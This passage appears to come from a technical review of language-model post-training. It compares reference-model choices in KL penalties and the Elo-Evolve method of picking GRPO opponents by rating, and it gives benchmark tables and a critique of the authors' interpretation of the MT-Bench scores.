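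Replacing the model in the KL penalty is a separate decision from changing the reference responses. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) lists methods that keep that model fixed, replace it periodically or always use the current policy. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), the reward is a ratio of two models' probabilities. Using the current policy instead of the SFT model in that ratio raised average accuracy on mathematics from 15.2% to 16.7% for one small model and from 3.8% to 4.8% for another. Neither paper's comparison involves a reference response.

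### Switching to stronger opponents

References can also change without coming from the current policy. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model against stored responses from three other models. The method gives the policy and these opponents Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict win rates from rating differences, and usually picks an opponent rated close to the policy. At the start, it picked the weakest opponent for about 79% of prompts. As the policy's rating rose, the method moved on to the two stronger opponents.

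The table compares this method with training against a single opponent. All runs use GRPO and win-or-lose rewards, and the results are from step 500.

| Opponent | AlpacaEval (%) | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.4 | 33.6 | 7.84 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2 | 35.8 | 7.99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.2 | 35.6 | 7.89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 34.3 | 7.86 |
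| Chosen by Elo rating | 51.2 | 38.0 | 7.82 |

Changing the opponent during training matched the best fixed opponent on the ordinary win rate and led by 2.2 points after length control. However, each win rate has a standard error of nearly 2 points, and the two approaches had almost the same length-controlled scores at steps 100 and 300. A response also got no reward if it was more than 300 words longer than the opponent's, so switching opponents changed the length limit too, which complicates the comparison.

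Zhao and colleagues attribute the low MT-Bench score to a decline in Qwen3-8B, by then the main opponent. But the opponents' responses were generated before training and never changed, so Qwen3-8B could not have declined. The drop they cite, from 8.15 to 7.86, is in the score of the policy trained against Qwen3-8B. In another run, the method switched abruptly to using Qwen3-8B as the only opponent, and the policy's AlpacaEval win rate later fell from 50.8% to 43.6%. Long training against one strong opponent may therefore have harmed the policy.
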